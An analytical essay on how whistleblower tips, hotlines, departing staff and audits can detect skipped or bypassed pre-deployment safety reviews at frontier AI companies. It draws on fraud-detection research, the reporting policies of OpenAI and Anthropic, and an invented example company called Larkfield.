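# Tips, hotlines and departing staff as detectors of bypassed AI safety reviews

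## Safety reviews, how they are bypassed and who can notice

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say they check new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. This pre-deployment safety review consists of the tests, assessments and sign-offs that a company's own rules require before it releases a model or puts it into wide use. The rules usually appear in a published safety framework, which lists the risks the company tests for and what it must do about the results. Most of the review happens out of public view. If staff skip or rush a test, the published documents may look much the same, and the people who were there may be the only ones who can tell.

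Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but a 2025 California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, puts the penalty at up to one million dollars per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the bargain behind the law, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. This checking is hardest when a company never ran the test in question.

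### What a review consists of

Safety reviews start with testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology, for instance, if it could give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not deploy a model above the High threshold until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model above the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but the same two thresholds still appear in the company's safety report from that November.

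OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for the laws of California and the European Union, explains how staff assess a model's dangerous abilities. Automated tests measure rough proxies for those abilities. Specialists may then try to get harmful help from the model by hand, and outside organisations may run longer studies. Staff can easily repeat an automated test on every version of a model. Manual testing is slow, so it is presumably more likely to be cut when a launch date is close.

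SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a dated record of one outside study. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, sent preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. Its testers found that an early variant, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused all along, so the gap was in a second layer of defence. Still, the test produced its finding in time for OpenAI to change the model, which a skipped test cannot do.

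The results feed into a written risk assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a Risk Report. In it, the company's experts describe how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, what each model can do, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. They must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. A model released between reports gets its own risk analysis if the company determines that it is significantly more capable than the models already analysed. Whether a step is required can therefore depend on the company's judgement, and a poor judgement would weaken the review without breaking any rule. OpenAI instead requires a written justification for each model, in which staff record why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable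 conditions that reasoning would fail.

Someone then has to sign off. At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, jointly approve the Risk Report. They then inform the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must approve it too.

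The last part of a safety review is a public report, usually called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on the day the model was released and covers the model's abilities in each risk area and its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, also includes evaluations by two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Most outsiders will only ever read this part of the review, and the people who write it depend on information from their colleagues.

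### Waivers, overrides and four forms of bypass

In auditing, a control is a step that an organisation requires to prevent or catch a failure. For example, a bank may require two signatures on a large payment, and an AI company may require a passed safety test before a release. Since no set of rules fits every situation, organisations also allow waivers, which are recorded exceptions to a control, approved by someone with the authority to grant them. A bypass occurs when nobody carries out a required step as the rules demand and no authorised exception covers it. The difference between a waiver and a bypass doesn't depend on how dangerous it is to skip the step, since a company can waive a very important test or bypass a minor one.

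*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a good example of a waiver. A company would have to file a digital fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using that version internally for anything but safety tests. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early for one specific incident, and a public body would later confirm or revoke the permission. Everyone could see who approved the exception and what it covers, and the company could not quietly delete the record.

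Management override is the use of a senior position to set aside a control that binds everyone else. It can cause any form of bypass, and it is hard to catch because the people who would normally refuse an exception may work for the person who wants it.

The table sets out the four forms that a bypass can take.

| Form of bypass | Example | What the files contain |
|---|---|---|
| A step omitted | Staff never run a required cyberattack test | No result, and perhaps no sign that one is missing |
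| A step cut short | Testers get three days for a test that the rules set at ten | A result that looks complete until someone checks the dates |
| A step done after the decision it should inform | Executives approve a release on Monday and receive the risk assessment on Thursday | A full set of documents, in the wrong order |
| An adverse result overruled by someone without authority | A head of product ships a model that failed its test, though only the chief executive may accept the risk | A failed test and a release, with no valid approval between them |

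To apply any of these labels, one has to know what the rules required and who was entitled to decide. For example, a test is cut short only if the rules set a length for it. The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with EU law on AI, recommends giving a model's evaluators at least twenty business days of access, as Kodama and Chen note. SecureBio had sixteen weekdays before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, but that does not make the test a bypass, because the twenty days are a recommendation.

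Whether a decision counts as a bypass also depends on who has the authority to make it. OpenAI's framework lets its leaders reject recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group, so doing so is not a bypass, even if it is unwise. It would be a bypass if a product manager did the same. An Anthropic chief executive who approved a Risk Report alone would also commit a bypass, because the policy calls for the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval as well.

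Many frameworks are less clear than these. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies used phrases like "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. Where a rule requires a test only "as appropriate", staff can skip the test without breaking the rule. The study evaluated documents, not conduct, and some companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

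### An invented release

Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to release a model, L3, on Tuesday the 20th. Larkfield's framework requires four tests on the exact version that customers will get. Three are automated and cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. The fourth is a safeguards test, in which specialists spend five working days trying to talk the model into giving forbidden help.

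The engineers finish the final version late, on Thursday the 15th, and L3 passes the automated tests overnight. If the safeguards test began on Friday, it would end on the 22nd, two days after the launch. The product manager points out that an earlier version passed the same test three weeks ago and that little has changed since. The head of product agrees and tells the testers not to run the test. Larkfield allows exceptions, but only its chief safety officer can grant one, and the officer must enter it in a register. Nobody asks the officer for an exception. Everyone involved may believe that L3 is safe, and they may be right, but they have skipped a required test without authorization.

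Six months later, an auditor opens the files and finds three test reports on the final version of L3 and a safeguards report, marked as a pass, on the earlier one. The risk assessment and the system card both contain the sentence "Specialists tested L3's safeguards before release and found them robust", which is true of the earlier version. The executive with the authority to approve the release signed the approval based on that assessment. The register of exceptions has no entry for L3, just as it would have none after a flawless review.

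At least four people know more than the files contain:

- The tester had cleared a week for the work and then heard that it was off.
- The engineer had set up the final version for the specialists and took it down again unused.
- The product manager knows why the test fell away, and that nobody asked for an exception.
- The author of the safety report went looking for a result on the final version, found none and chose a sentence that would cover the gap.

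None of these people necessarily knows the whole story. A review is bypassed when a required step is skipped without authorisation. The tester can confirm only that the step was skipped, because the chief safety officer may have granted an exception without the tester knowing. The executive who signed may know nothing about the bypass.

Outside testers can sometimes notice a bypassed review too, since they know what they tested and when, but they seldom know what the company's own staff did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces. The chief executives of frontier companies have recently committed to hosting evaluators with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. If they follow through, more people will be able to notice a case like Larkfield's.

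### Why a sample of the exceptions cannot contain it

The auditor in this story might belong to internal audit, the part of an organisation that checks, independently of management, whether controls are well designed and work. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, stresses that such a team answers to the board and not to senior management. Seven of the twelve AI companies whose safety rules Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for internal audit.

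An auditor checking whether Larkfield misuses exceptions would naturally start with the register. Suppose it holds 40 entries and the auditor draws 10 at random. Each entry has a one in four chance of selection. A larger sample would raise that chance, but the L3 release has no entry, so the auditor would not find it there even after reading all 40. Statisticians call this a coverage error, which means that the list being sampled leaves out what the auditor is looking for.

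Even if Larkfield's staff were more diligent, the register would be the wrong place to look for bypassed reviews, because a proper entry is a waiver, which by definition is not a bypass. An auditor can find defective waivers there, such as those with the wrong approver or a date after the launch, and these are worth finding. But a clean sample supports a conclusion only about the exceptions that people wrote down, and the people who write them down are probably the careful ones.

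A better audit would start from the list of all releases and, for each one, ask for the result of every required test, matched to the version that shipped. This would work at Larkfield, because the safeguards report has the wrong version number. Anthropic commits to a similar check, an outside review about once a year of whether it kept to its main procedural commitments. The argument from sampling therefore applies only to audits of recorded exceptions. But to audit every release, the auditor must be able to turn the framework into a checklist, which is hard when the wording is loose, and must have version records that nobody has altered.

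Technical records could fill part of the gap. The fingerprints annawang proposes would establish which version existed on which day. Anthropic aims to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for, among other things, worrying behaviour by insiders. At Larkfield, such a log might well show that an engineer set up the final version for testing and took it down unused, but it would probably not include the conversation in which the head of product cancelled the test.

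Some bypassed reviews come to light only if someone who was there speaks up. A tip is a report of suspected wrongdoing by a person who noticed it, made through any formal or informal channel. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who takes such a report to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Auditors in other fields rely heavily on such people. Tips have uncovered more workplace fraud than any other method in every edition of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' survey since 2002, when it first tracked how frauds came to light.

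Tips and departures can fail to reveal a bypassed safety review, as would happen if all four people at Larkfield kept what they knew to themselves. They can also raise a false alarm, as would happen if the tester reported a missing test that the chief safety officer had waived. Their value to an auditor depends on how often each of these happens and on whether the auditor can tell a sound report from a mistaken one.

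## What fraud surveys show about tips and how far it applies to AI safety reviews

Nobody has measured how often insiders expose a bypassed safety review. The closest figures come from studies of workplace fraud, mainly surveys by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. These studies are good evidence that tips expose more fraud than auditors do, but they don't show that tips expose most fraud. Some of the reasons tips work well against fraud also don't apply at an AI company.

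### What ACFE counted

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of occupational fraud from 143 countries and territories. In occupational fraud, people use their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. About 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, 45% involved corruption and 6% involved false financial statements. Some cases fall into more than one category.

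ACFE gathered the cases through an online survey of certified fraud examiners from July to September 2025, asking each to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. ACFE could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. It accepted a case only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. About 22% of the respondents were internal auditors, so the sample is probably not biased against internal audit.

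ACFE asked how each fraud first came to light, which it calls the initial detection method. Tips accounted for 43% of cases, internal audit for 15% and management review (checks by managers) for 13%. No other method accounted for more than 5%, and external auditors were first in 2% of cases. Tips also accounted for 43% of cases in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024).

The 43% includes tips from people outside the organisation. Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% were anonymous. (Examiners could name more than one source.) Employee tips therefore opened roughly 24% of all cases (55% of 43%), though some of the anonymous tips presumably came from employees too. For a question about insiders, 24% is a better starting point than 43%, and it is much closer to the 15% of cases that internal audit detected.

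Of the tips made through formal channels, 46% came through web forms, 34% by email and 23% by telephone. Others told someone at work, most often their direct supervisor (32%). That may be awkward in a case like Larkfield's, where the tester's supervisor could well work for the person who cancelled the test.

ACFE also compared the median loss and duration of fraud at victim organisations with and without certain controls. Those with a hotline lost $100,000 over 11 or 12 months (ACFE gives both figures), compared with $150,000 over 17 months for those without one. Those that trained employees to recognise fraud lost $85,000 over 12 months, compared with $141,000 over 15 months for those that did not. Organisations with both a hotline and training lost $85,000 over 11 months, and those with neither lost $175,000 over 18 months.

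Organisations with hotlines had losses a third lower than those without, but this association doesn't show that hotlines caused the difference. All 18 controls in the survey came with lower losses. Organisations with a code of conduct had half the median loss of those without one, a bigger gap than for hotlines. A code of conduct is just a document, and I doubt that many fraud examiners would choose one over a working hotline. A more likely explanation is that well-run organisations tend to have codes, hotlines and many other things that limit fraud. The comparison also groups all hotlines together, although how well one works depends on how the company runs it.

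ACFE overstates the link between training and tips from employees. It concluded that trained employees were more than twice as likely to send a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of the employees who sent one worked for organisations that trained their staff and 29% for organisations that didn't. But 67% of all the victim organisations in the survey trained their employees, so most of these tips would come from trained staff even if training did nothing. Allowing for this, tips from employees were only about 1.2 times as common at the organisations that trained them.

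### Why a large share can go with many missed cases

The 43% is the share of detected frauds that were exposed by a tip. Estimating the chance that a tip will expose a given fraud would also require knowing how many frauds went undetected.

Suppose staff at a group of AI companies bypass 100 required steps in a year. Internal auditors have time to examine 10 of these cases and recognise 8 as bypasses. Staff know of 60 and report 20. If the auditors' 8 and the reported 20 don't overlap, the companies learn of 28 bypasses, 20 of them (71%) from tips.

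In this example, auditors recognise 80% of the bypasses they examine, while staff report only a third of those they know about. Tips still reveal more bypasses than audits do (20 compared with 8) because staff know about 60 and auditors examine only 10. The remaining 72 stay hidden, although staff know about at least 32 of them.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Scenario | Found by audit | Reported by staff | Tips as a share of detections | Still hidden |
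|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 8 | 20 | 71% | 72 |
| Staff grow afraid and report half as many | 8 | 10 | 56% | 82 |
| Audit examines 50 cases with the same accuracy | 40 | 20 | 33% | 40 |

Tips remain the leading detection method when staff grow afraid to report, even though ten more bypasses stay hidden. When auditors examine more cases, the share of detected bypasses found through tips falls by more than half because the companies catch far more, while staff report exactly as much as before. A company therefore can't judge its reporting culture by the share of problems that tips uncover.

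Internal audit's 15% needs a similar correction, because only about 80% of the victims in ACFE's survey had an internal audit department. If all of audit's detections happened at those organisations, its share there was 15 out of 80, or about 19%. Tips still had a larger share there. Even if tips had exposed every fraud at the organisations without an audit department, they would account for at least 23 of the 80 cases at organisations with one, or about 29%.

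The way ACFE chose its cases may also favour tips. It accepted only cases in which examiners had finished the investigation and identified the culprit, and a tip presumably makes both easier because it often names a suspect. Examiners also reported only their largest case, though 29% had investigated more than 20 in two years. If tips tend to expose larger frauds than audits do, the survey overstates the share of frauds detected by tips. ACFE's report doesn't establish whether they do, because a chart and a table in it give different median losses for the same detection methods.

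Finally, the survey includes only cases where an examiner concluded that fraud had taken place, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how likely a particular tip is to be true.

### Who exposes fraud at large companies

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, used news coverage to identify who exposed frauds, rather than asking investigators. They started with shareholder lawsuits against large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and screened out the weak ones, which left 216 alleged frauds. For each case, they searched typically about 800 articles to find who first brought the fraud to light. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board.

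Employees exposed 17% of these 152 frauds, slightly more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%. Industry regulators and the news media exposed 13% each, auditors about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, 7%. The economists concluded that detecting fraud depends on many different groups.

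The figure for employees is probably too low. The study credits whoever set off the scandal, even if that was a journalist or short seller who got the details from a secret source inside the company. In the case of the energy company Enron, it credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee widely known as the Enron whistleblower. The study also excludes frauds that companies revealed themselves, some of which may have begun with an internal tip.

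Still, this study, in which employees have a narrower lead over other detectors, is in one respect a closer match for AI safety reviews than ACFE's. Most of ACFE's cases involve people stealing from their employer. The shareholder lawsuits concern companies that allegedly misled outsiders, which is nearer to what Larkfield did when it published a sentence about testing that was true only of an earlier version.

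Dyck and colleagues attribute employees' role in exposing fraud mainly to their easier access to information. Employees come across signs of fraud in their normal work, while a short seller or a lawyer has to look for them. In their analysis, people without direct access to inside information were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud. This effect disappeared when they gave more weight to frauds with larger settlements and fines. They infer that the effort of finding information matters less when the stakes are high. Consistent with this, the media's share of exposed frauds rose to almost a quarter under that weighting.

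Money also affects whether people report fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of what it recovers. Such cases are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

Most employees had little to gain from speaking up and a lot to lose. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, they did not identify themselves individually. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under duress or seen their responsibilities change significantly. These figures cover only employees who chose to speak up, so those who stayed silent may have expected even worse.

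After the scandals at Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom, a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, and their share of fraud detections rose from 6% to 24%. This suggests that auditors had been finding little partly because they did not see looking for fraud as their job. The same could be true at AI companies. An internal audit team told to check every release might find many bypasses that now come to light only through tips, or not at all.

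### How much fraud stays hidden

To learn how many frauds nobody detects, researchers need a group of companies that suddenly come under much closer scrutiny than the rest. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and collapsed after the scandal. About a fifth of large listed American companies had used Andersen and had to find new auditors. Those auditors, along with journalists and investors, had good reason to examine the companies' books closely.

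The economists compared how often frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 came to light in the two groups. Let F be the share of companies committing fraud, which they assumed was the same for Andersen's clients and everyone else. Let d be the chance that a fraud comes to light under ordinary scrutiny, and D the chance under heavy scrutiny. The share of companies with an exposed fraud is then F × d in the ordinary group and F × D in the Andersen group. Dividing the first by the second cancels F and leaves d/D. Since D can't exceed 1, d can't be higher than d/D.

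In an interview for the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Dyck said the former Andersen clients had three times as much detected fraud as other companies. Detected fraud at other companies was an estimated 0.33 times the level at former Andersen clients, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. In normal times, therefore, tips, audits, regulators and the press together uncover at most about a third of frauds.

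The estimate depends on the definition of fraud. It is 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed and 0.52 for cases in which the SEC took enforcement action over accounting. The cases are allegations, since companies nearly always settle before a verdict. The weakest point is probably the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were, some of the extra fraud found among them came from their greater dishonesty, and ordinary scrutiny works better than the study suggests. The economists defend the assumption by citing earlier research, which found that Andersen's clients did not have to correct their accounts more often than similar companies.

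Nobody knows whether the same proportion applies to the thefts in ACFE's survey. If it did, tips would expose 43% of a third, or roughly one fraud in seven, so they could be the best method available and still miss most frauds.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Bypassed safety reviews resemble fraud in several ways that should make tips useful. One is that the records may not reveal what happened. Fraud investigators often have a false document to work with, since the culprit had created fraudulent paperwork in 39% of ACFE's cases and only 11% involved no concealment. At Larkfield, nobody forged anything, and the files contain a genuine report on the wrong version. When auditors have less to find on paper, they depend more on the people who were there, so tips could well make up a larger share of detections than they do for fraud. This argument is much weaker at a company where auditors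 match every release to its required tests.

AI companies also have staff who understand what they see. The Larkfield tester learned of the bypass without looking for it, because a week's work disappeared from the calendar. An outsider would need to know which version shipped, which version the specialists tested, and that the framework doesn't accept one in place of the other. Dyck and colleagues describe this advantage in access to information, which is probably larger for a technical test than for an inflated invoice.

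Both settings also involve pressure from above. ACFE reports that the override of controls was the main weakness in 19% of cases. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees, and the median loss was more than nine times as high. Senior people can presumably deflect questions that a junior employee would have to answer. Staff can get around them by sending a tip to the board instead of objecting to their own manager.

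But the same pressure can also stop people from reporting, so although management override makes tips more necessary, it probably makes them rarer. If staff readily reported their bosses, executives' frauds might come to light sooner than they do.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that skipping a safety test leaves no money missing. A theft leaves a gap between what an organisation has and what it should have, which someone may notice without suspecting anyone. Account reconciliation, in which staff compare two sets of records that should agree, exposed 5% of the frauds in ACFE's survey. A missing sum also helps to confirm a tip. If a safety test is skipped and the model turns out to be harmless, people may never have a reason to ask about the test.

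Fraud also tends to give colleagues a long time to become suspicious. The median case in the survey lasted 12 months, so someone who said nothing at first could still speak up months later. Larkfield's bypass took only one conversation and a few days. Afterwards the tester moved on to other work and began to forget exactly what the head of product had said.

AI safety rules are also easier to dispute than fraud rules. Few people would argue that an employee may pay personal bills from a company account, but many safety frameworks are worded so loosely that two honest people can disagree about whether anyone bypassed a test. Staff may then fail to recognise a bypass, or report something that the rules allow. In the earlier example, staff might know about far fewer than 60 bypasses, and investigators would have trouble closing many of the cases they heard about.

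A bypassed safety review may have very few witnesses. Suppose each witness has a 10% chance of reporting the bypass, regardless of what the others do. With 20 witnesses, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With four, as at Larkfield, it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. In reality the witnesses' decisions are not independent, since they may share a manager and may each expect someone else to speak. Anonymity also protects people less in a small group. If only four people knew that the test was off, the head of product could guess who had reported it without being given a name.

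People outside the company can't help as much either. Customers, vendors and competitors sent 34% of the tips in ACFE's survey. A customer can notice a false bill, but someone using L3 can't tell whether specialists tested its safeguards before the launch. If nobody else had found the cases these outsiders exposed, tips would still lead, but by less, with about a third of the remaining detections against about 18% for internal audit. Outside testers such as SecureBio are the closest equivalent to vendors, and there are few of them.

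The law may also be less helpful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that releasing a model against a company's own safety policy may not violate any existing law, while many whistleblower protections cover only legal violations. California has since passed SB 53, which changed that for large developers' published frameworks. An internal rule left out of the framework may still have no legal force. An employee who reports a colleague for breaking such a rule takes a risk, and a regulator may have no reason to investigate.

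Even without these differences, it would be a mistake to apply the 43% to AI companies. Only 91 of ACFE's cases came from technology companies, and only 15 involved a culprit in research and development. The share for tips also varies by region: it was 54% in Latin America and the Caribbean but 36% in the United States and Canada, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Tips detect so much fraud because staff are present at far more decisions than auditors can examine, and that is probably true at AI companies too. An AI company that relies on audit alone will miss bypasses that employees could have reported, though nobody can say how many.

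### No comparable count for AI companies

No survey or register records how bypassed safety reviews at AI companies first came to light. *AI Companies*, a comparison by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), found that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral publish no data on the outcomes of their whistleblowing systems, such as how many reports they receive and resolve. Publishing such data is fairly common in other industries. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

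The comparison is undated, and some companies' policies may have changed since. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* likewise reported that OpenAI had not committed to publishing outcomes and that it was unclear whether Anthropic would. According to The Information, one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after the group asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

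AIWI is also asking staff at leading AI companies, in an anonymous survey, what concerns they could raise, what keeps them from speaking up and which channels they would use. It plans to publish a report. The answers could give a first idea of how many concerns go unreported, but participation is voluntary, and people with a grievance may be more likely to take part.

A proper comparison with fraud would start from confirmed bypasses of safety reviews and record how each one was first detected, as ACFE's survey does for fraud cases. Counts of internal reports would not be enough, because a company might receive 50 reports in a year with none about a safety review, or receive none because nobody trusts the system. With so few companies at the frontier, there might be too few confirmed bypasses to calculate reliable percentages.

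For every confirmed bypass, including those that audit found by itself, an auditor inside one company could still ask which employees had known about it beforehand and whether they had told anyone. The answers would show how many bypasses staff knew about but didn't report, which is more useful than a percentage and isn't measured in ACFE's survey. In the invented example, staff knew about 60 bypasses and reported 20.

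## How an internal report travels inside an AI company

Suppose the tester at Larkfield decides to report that nobody tested the safeguards of the final version of L3. The company's reporting policy determines who reads the report, who investigates it and whether it reaches the board. Among the leading Western developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published such a policy by January 2026. At both companies, a report of a bypass can reach the board. But the people who handle it first may include someone who approved the release, and they may treat a claim that someone skipped a required step as a difference of opinion.

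### Anthropic: from a question to the board

Anthropic's reporting policy covers only failures to comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the company had separate policies for other misconduct but had not published them. Anthropic revised the reporting policy in February 2026 and posted the new version in March.

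The narrow scope matters because Anthropic has two safety frameworks. The RSP is voluntary, and its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might carry out sabotage, and the automation of research. The Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53 and other laws, also covers cyberattacks. An employee who sees colleagues skip a required cyberattack test may therefore have witnessed a breach of the compliance framework but not of the RSP, and may need another channel to report it.

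Since the February revision, employees can ask informally whether something might violate the RSP without triggering an investigation. This suits a tester who is unsure whether the rules require a test on the final version, or whether someone granted an exception, and it could clear up a false alarm in an afternoon. But if the tester is told that the result from an earlier version was close enough and accepts that answer, the concern may end there without anyone checking the files. The board may not learn of the question either, since Anthropic's commitment to keep directors informed covers reports. An auditor should ask whether anyone keeps a list of informal questions and how many of them became formal reports.

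An employee can make a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline. When AIWI examined the original policy in December 2025, Anthropic used a reporting tool from the outside firm NAVEX. The policy also seemed to let research partners and evaluation organisations use the channel, though AIWI still wanted to clarify who was covered. If they are covered, an outside tester who finds an error in a company's account of its tests can report it there.

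Anonymity offers little protection when only four people knew about a cancelled test. Anthropic's RSP helps somewhat, perhaps by accident, because it commits the company to sharing its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. If 200 people at Larkfield had read that specialists tested L3's safeguards, any of them could have asked which version the specialists used. The tester could then have raised the problem by asking that question, without mentioning the cancelled week of work. The protection would still be limited, because only someone who knew of the cancellation would have a strong reason to ask.

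Anthropic's compliance team sorts the formal reports. It has to judge whether the facts, if true, would break the rules, and its own company's history suggests that this can be difficult. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and disclosed four shortfalls:

- Staff finished a round of evaluations three days after the required three-month interval had ended.
- They replaced the tasks in a test of how well models work on their own, without updating the policy, as one reading of it required.
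- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step.
- The tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. It lengthened the interval to six months and clarified the ambiguous wording behind the first two. An employee who had reported the three-day delay would have been right, but a busy compliance team might have dismissed the report as trivial. Two careful readers could have disagreed about whether there was anything to report about the autonomy test. Anthropic attributes these findings to its own review and does not mention a tip, so a company can find at least some lapses by checking its conduct against its rules.

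By default, the Responsible Scaling Officer leads the investigation, but also approves deployment decisions and decides how to interpret the RSP. If an employee reports that the company released a model without a required test, the investigator may be one of the people who approved the release.

There are good reasons to involve the chief safety officer. At Larkfield, the officer could quickly confirm that nobody had asked for an exception, and would have good reason to be annoyed about it. But the officer has a conflict of interest if they were involved in the bypass. An officer who had told the head of product over lunch that the test could wait, and never recorded this in the register, would be investigating their own conduct.

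Anthropic therefore gives staff a choice of recipient. At least one must be an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and when a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one must be a board member. (Under the December 2025 version of the reporting policy, reports about the officer went to the company's president.) But this choice helps only if the reporter recognises the conflict. The Larkfield tester knows that the head of product cancelled the test but not what anyone said over lunch, so the report would probably go to the default recipient. A company could avoid the problem by automatically sending any report about a release to someone who did not approve it. That would also cover the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports jointly with the officer but is not mentioned in the RSP's rule about a board recipient.

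Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance, including those that investigators could not substantiate. This is a strength because a director can ask why the company dismissed a report. If investigators substantiate a report that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly notify the board and may also tell the public.

A confirmed bypass does not necessarily meet that second condition. Suppose investigators at Larkfield confirm that nobody ran the safeguards test, but L3 has caused no trouble in its first weeks. They might decide that the risk is not material and leave the matter for the next quarterly update, up to three months away. Without the test, they have little basis for that judgement. A safer rule would be to treat the risk as material until someone has run the test.

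The RSP requires Anthropic to investigate promptly and document its findings, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require the company to tell the reporter the outcome. Telling the reporter helps catch mistakes as well as maintain morale. For example, an investigator who opened Larkfield's files would find a safeguards report marked as a pass and might close the case. If the tester heard about this, a one-line reply pointing to the version number would be enough to reopen the case.

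### OpenAI: misconduct or a safety concern

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is much broader. It covers harassment, fraud and security as well as AI safety, and applies to employees, contractors and interns. Staff can go to a manager, the compliance team, human resources or the legal department, or use the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports by voice or in writing. OpenAI's announcement of the policy (2026) dates the line to April 2024.

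OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns in different ways, and a report of a bypassed review could count as either.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant examples | Breaking a law on AI safety, or intentionally breaking OpenAI's own AI safety policies | Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, or gaps in testing or launch processes |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | The compliance team, with subject-matter experts |
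| What they do | Gather documents, interview people and decide whether anyone broke a law or policy | Find out whether the right people made the decision with enough information |
| What the reporter hears | An acknowledgement within 2 business days and an update within 30 days, barring special circumstances | A message when the review ends, with no deadline |
| Who may hear of it next | The appropriate manager and, in serious cases, the board's audit committee | Senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

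A compliance officer could defend either classification in the Larkfield case, and much depends on the choice. The head of product cancelled the test on purpose but may have believed the earlier result was good enough, so it is unclear whether this was an intentional violation. But OpenAI counts breaking the law as misconduct without mentioning intent, and SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks.

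If the officer chose the safety process, the reviewers might ask whether an executive with the right authority had approved L3 and had a risk assessment to read, and the answer to both questions is yes. They would find the gap only if they compared the version number in the safeguards report with the version that shipped. An expert reviewer might well do that, but OpenAI does not consider this process a formal investigation and does not list document gathering or interviews among its steps.

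OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping its informal process for safety concerns separate from formal investigations. Many safety concerns are honest disagreements about how much risk to accept, and staff might raise fewer of them if each one led to interviews and possible discipline. But whether a required test took place is a question of fact. OpenAI could keep the informal process for disagreements and send every claim of a missing step to investigators.

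Many concerns may never reach the compliance team. OpenAI tells staff that safety concerns are often best raised in normal discussions, because they take a lot of context to assess, and that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for most arguments about a launch, but a tester who objected in a meeting and was overruled may think they have already reported the concern. OpenAI expects managers to pass concerns on, so some of these objections may still reach the compliance team.

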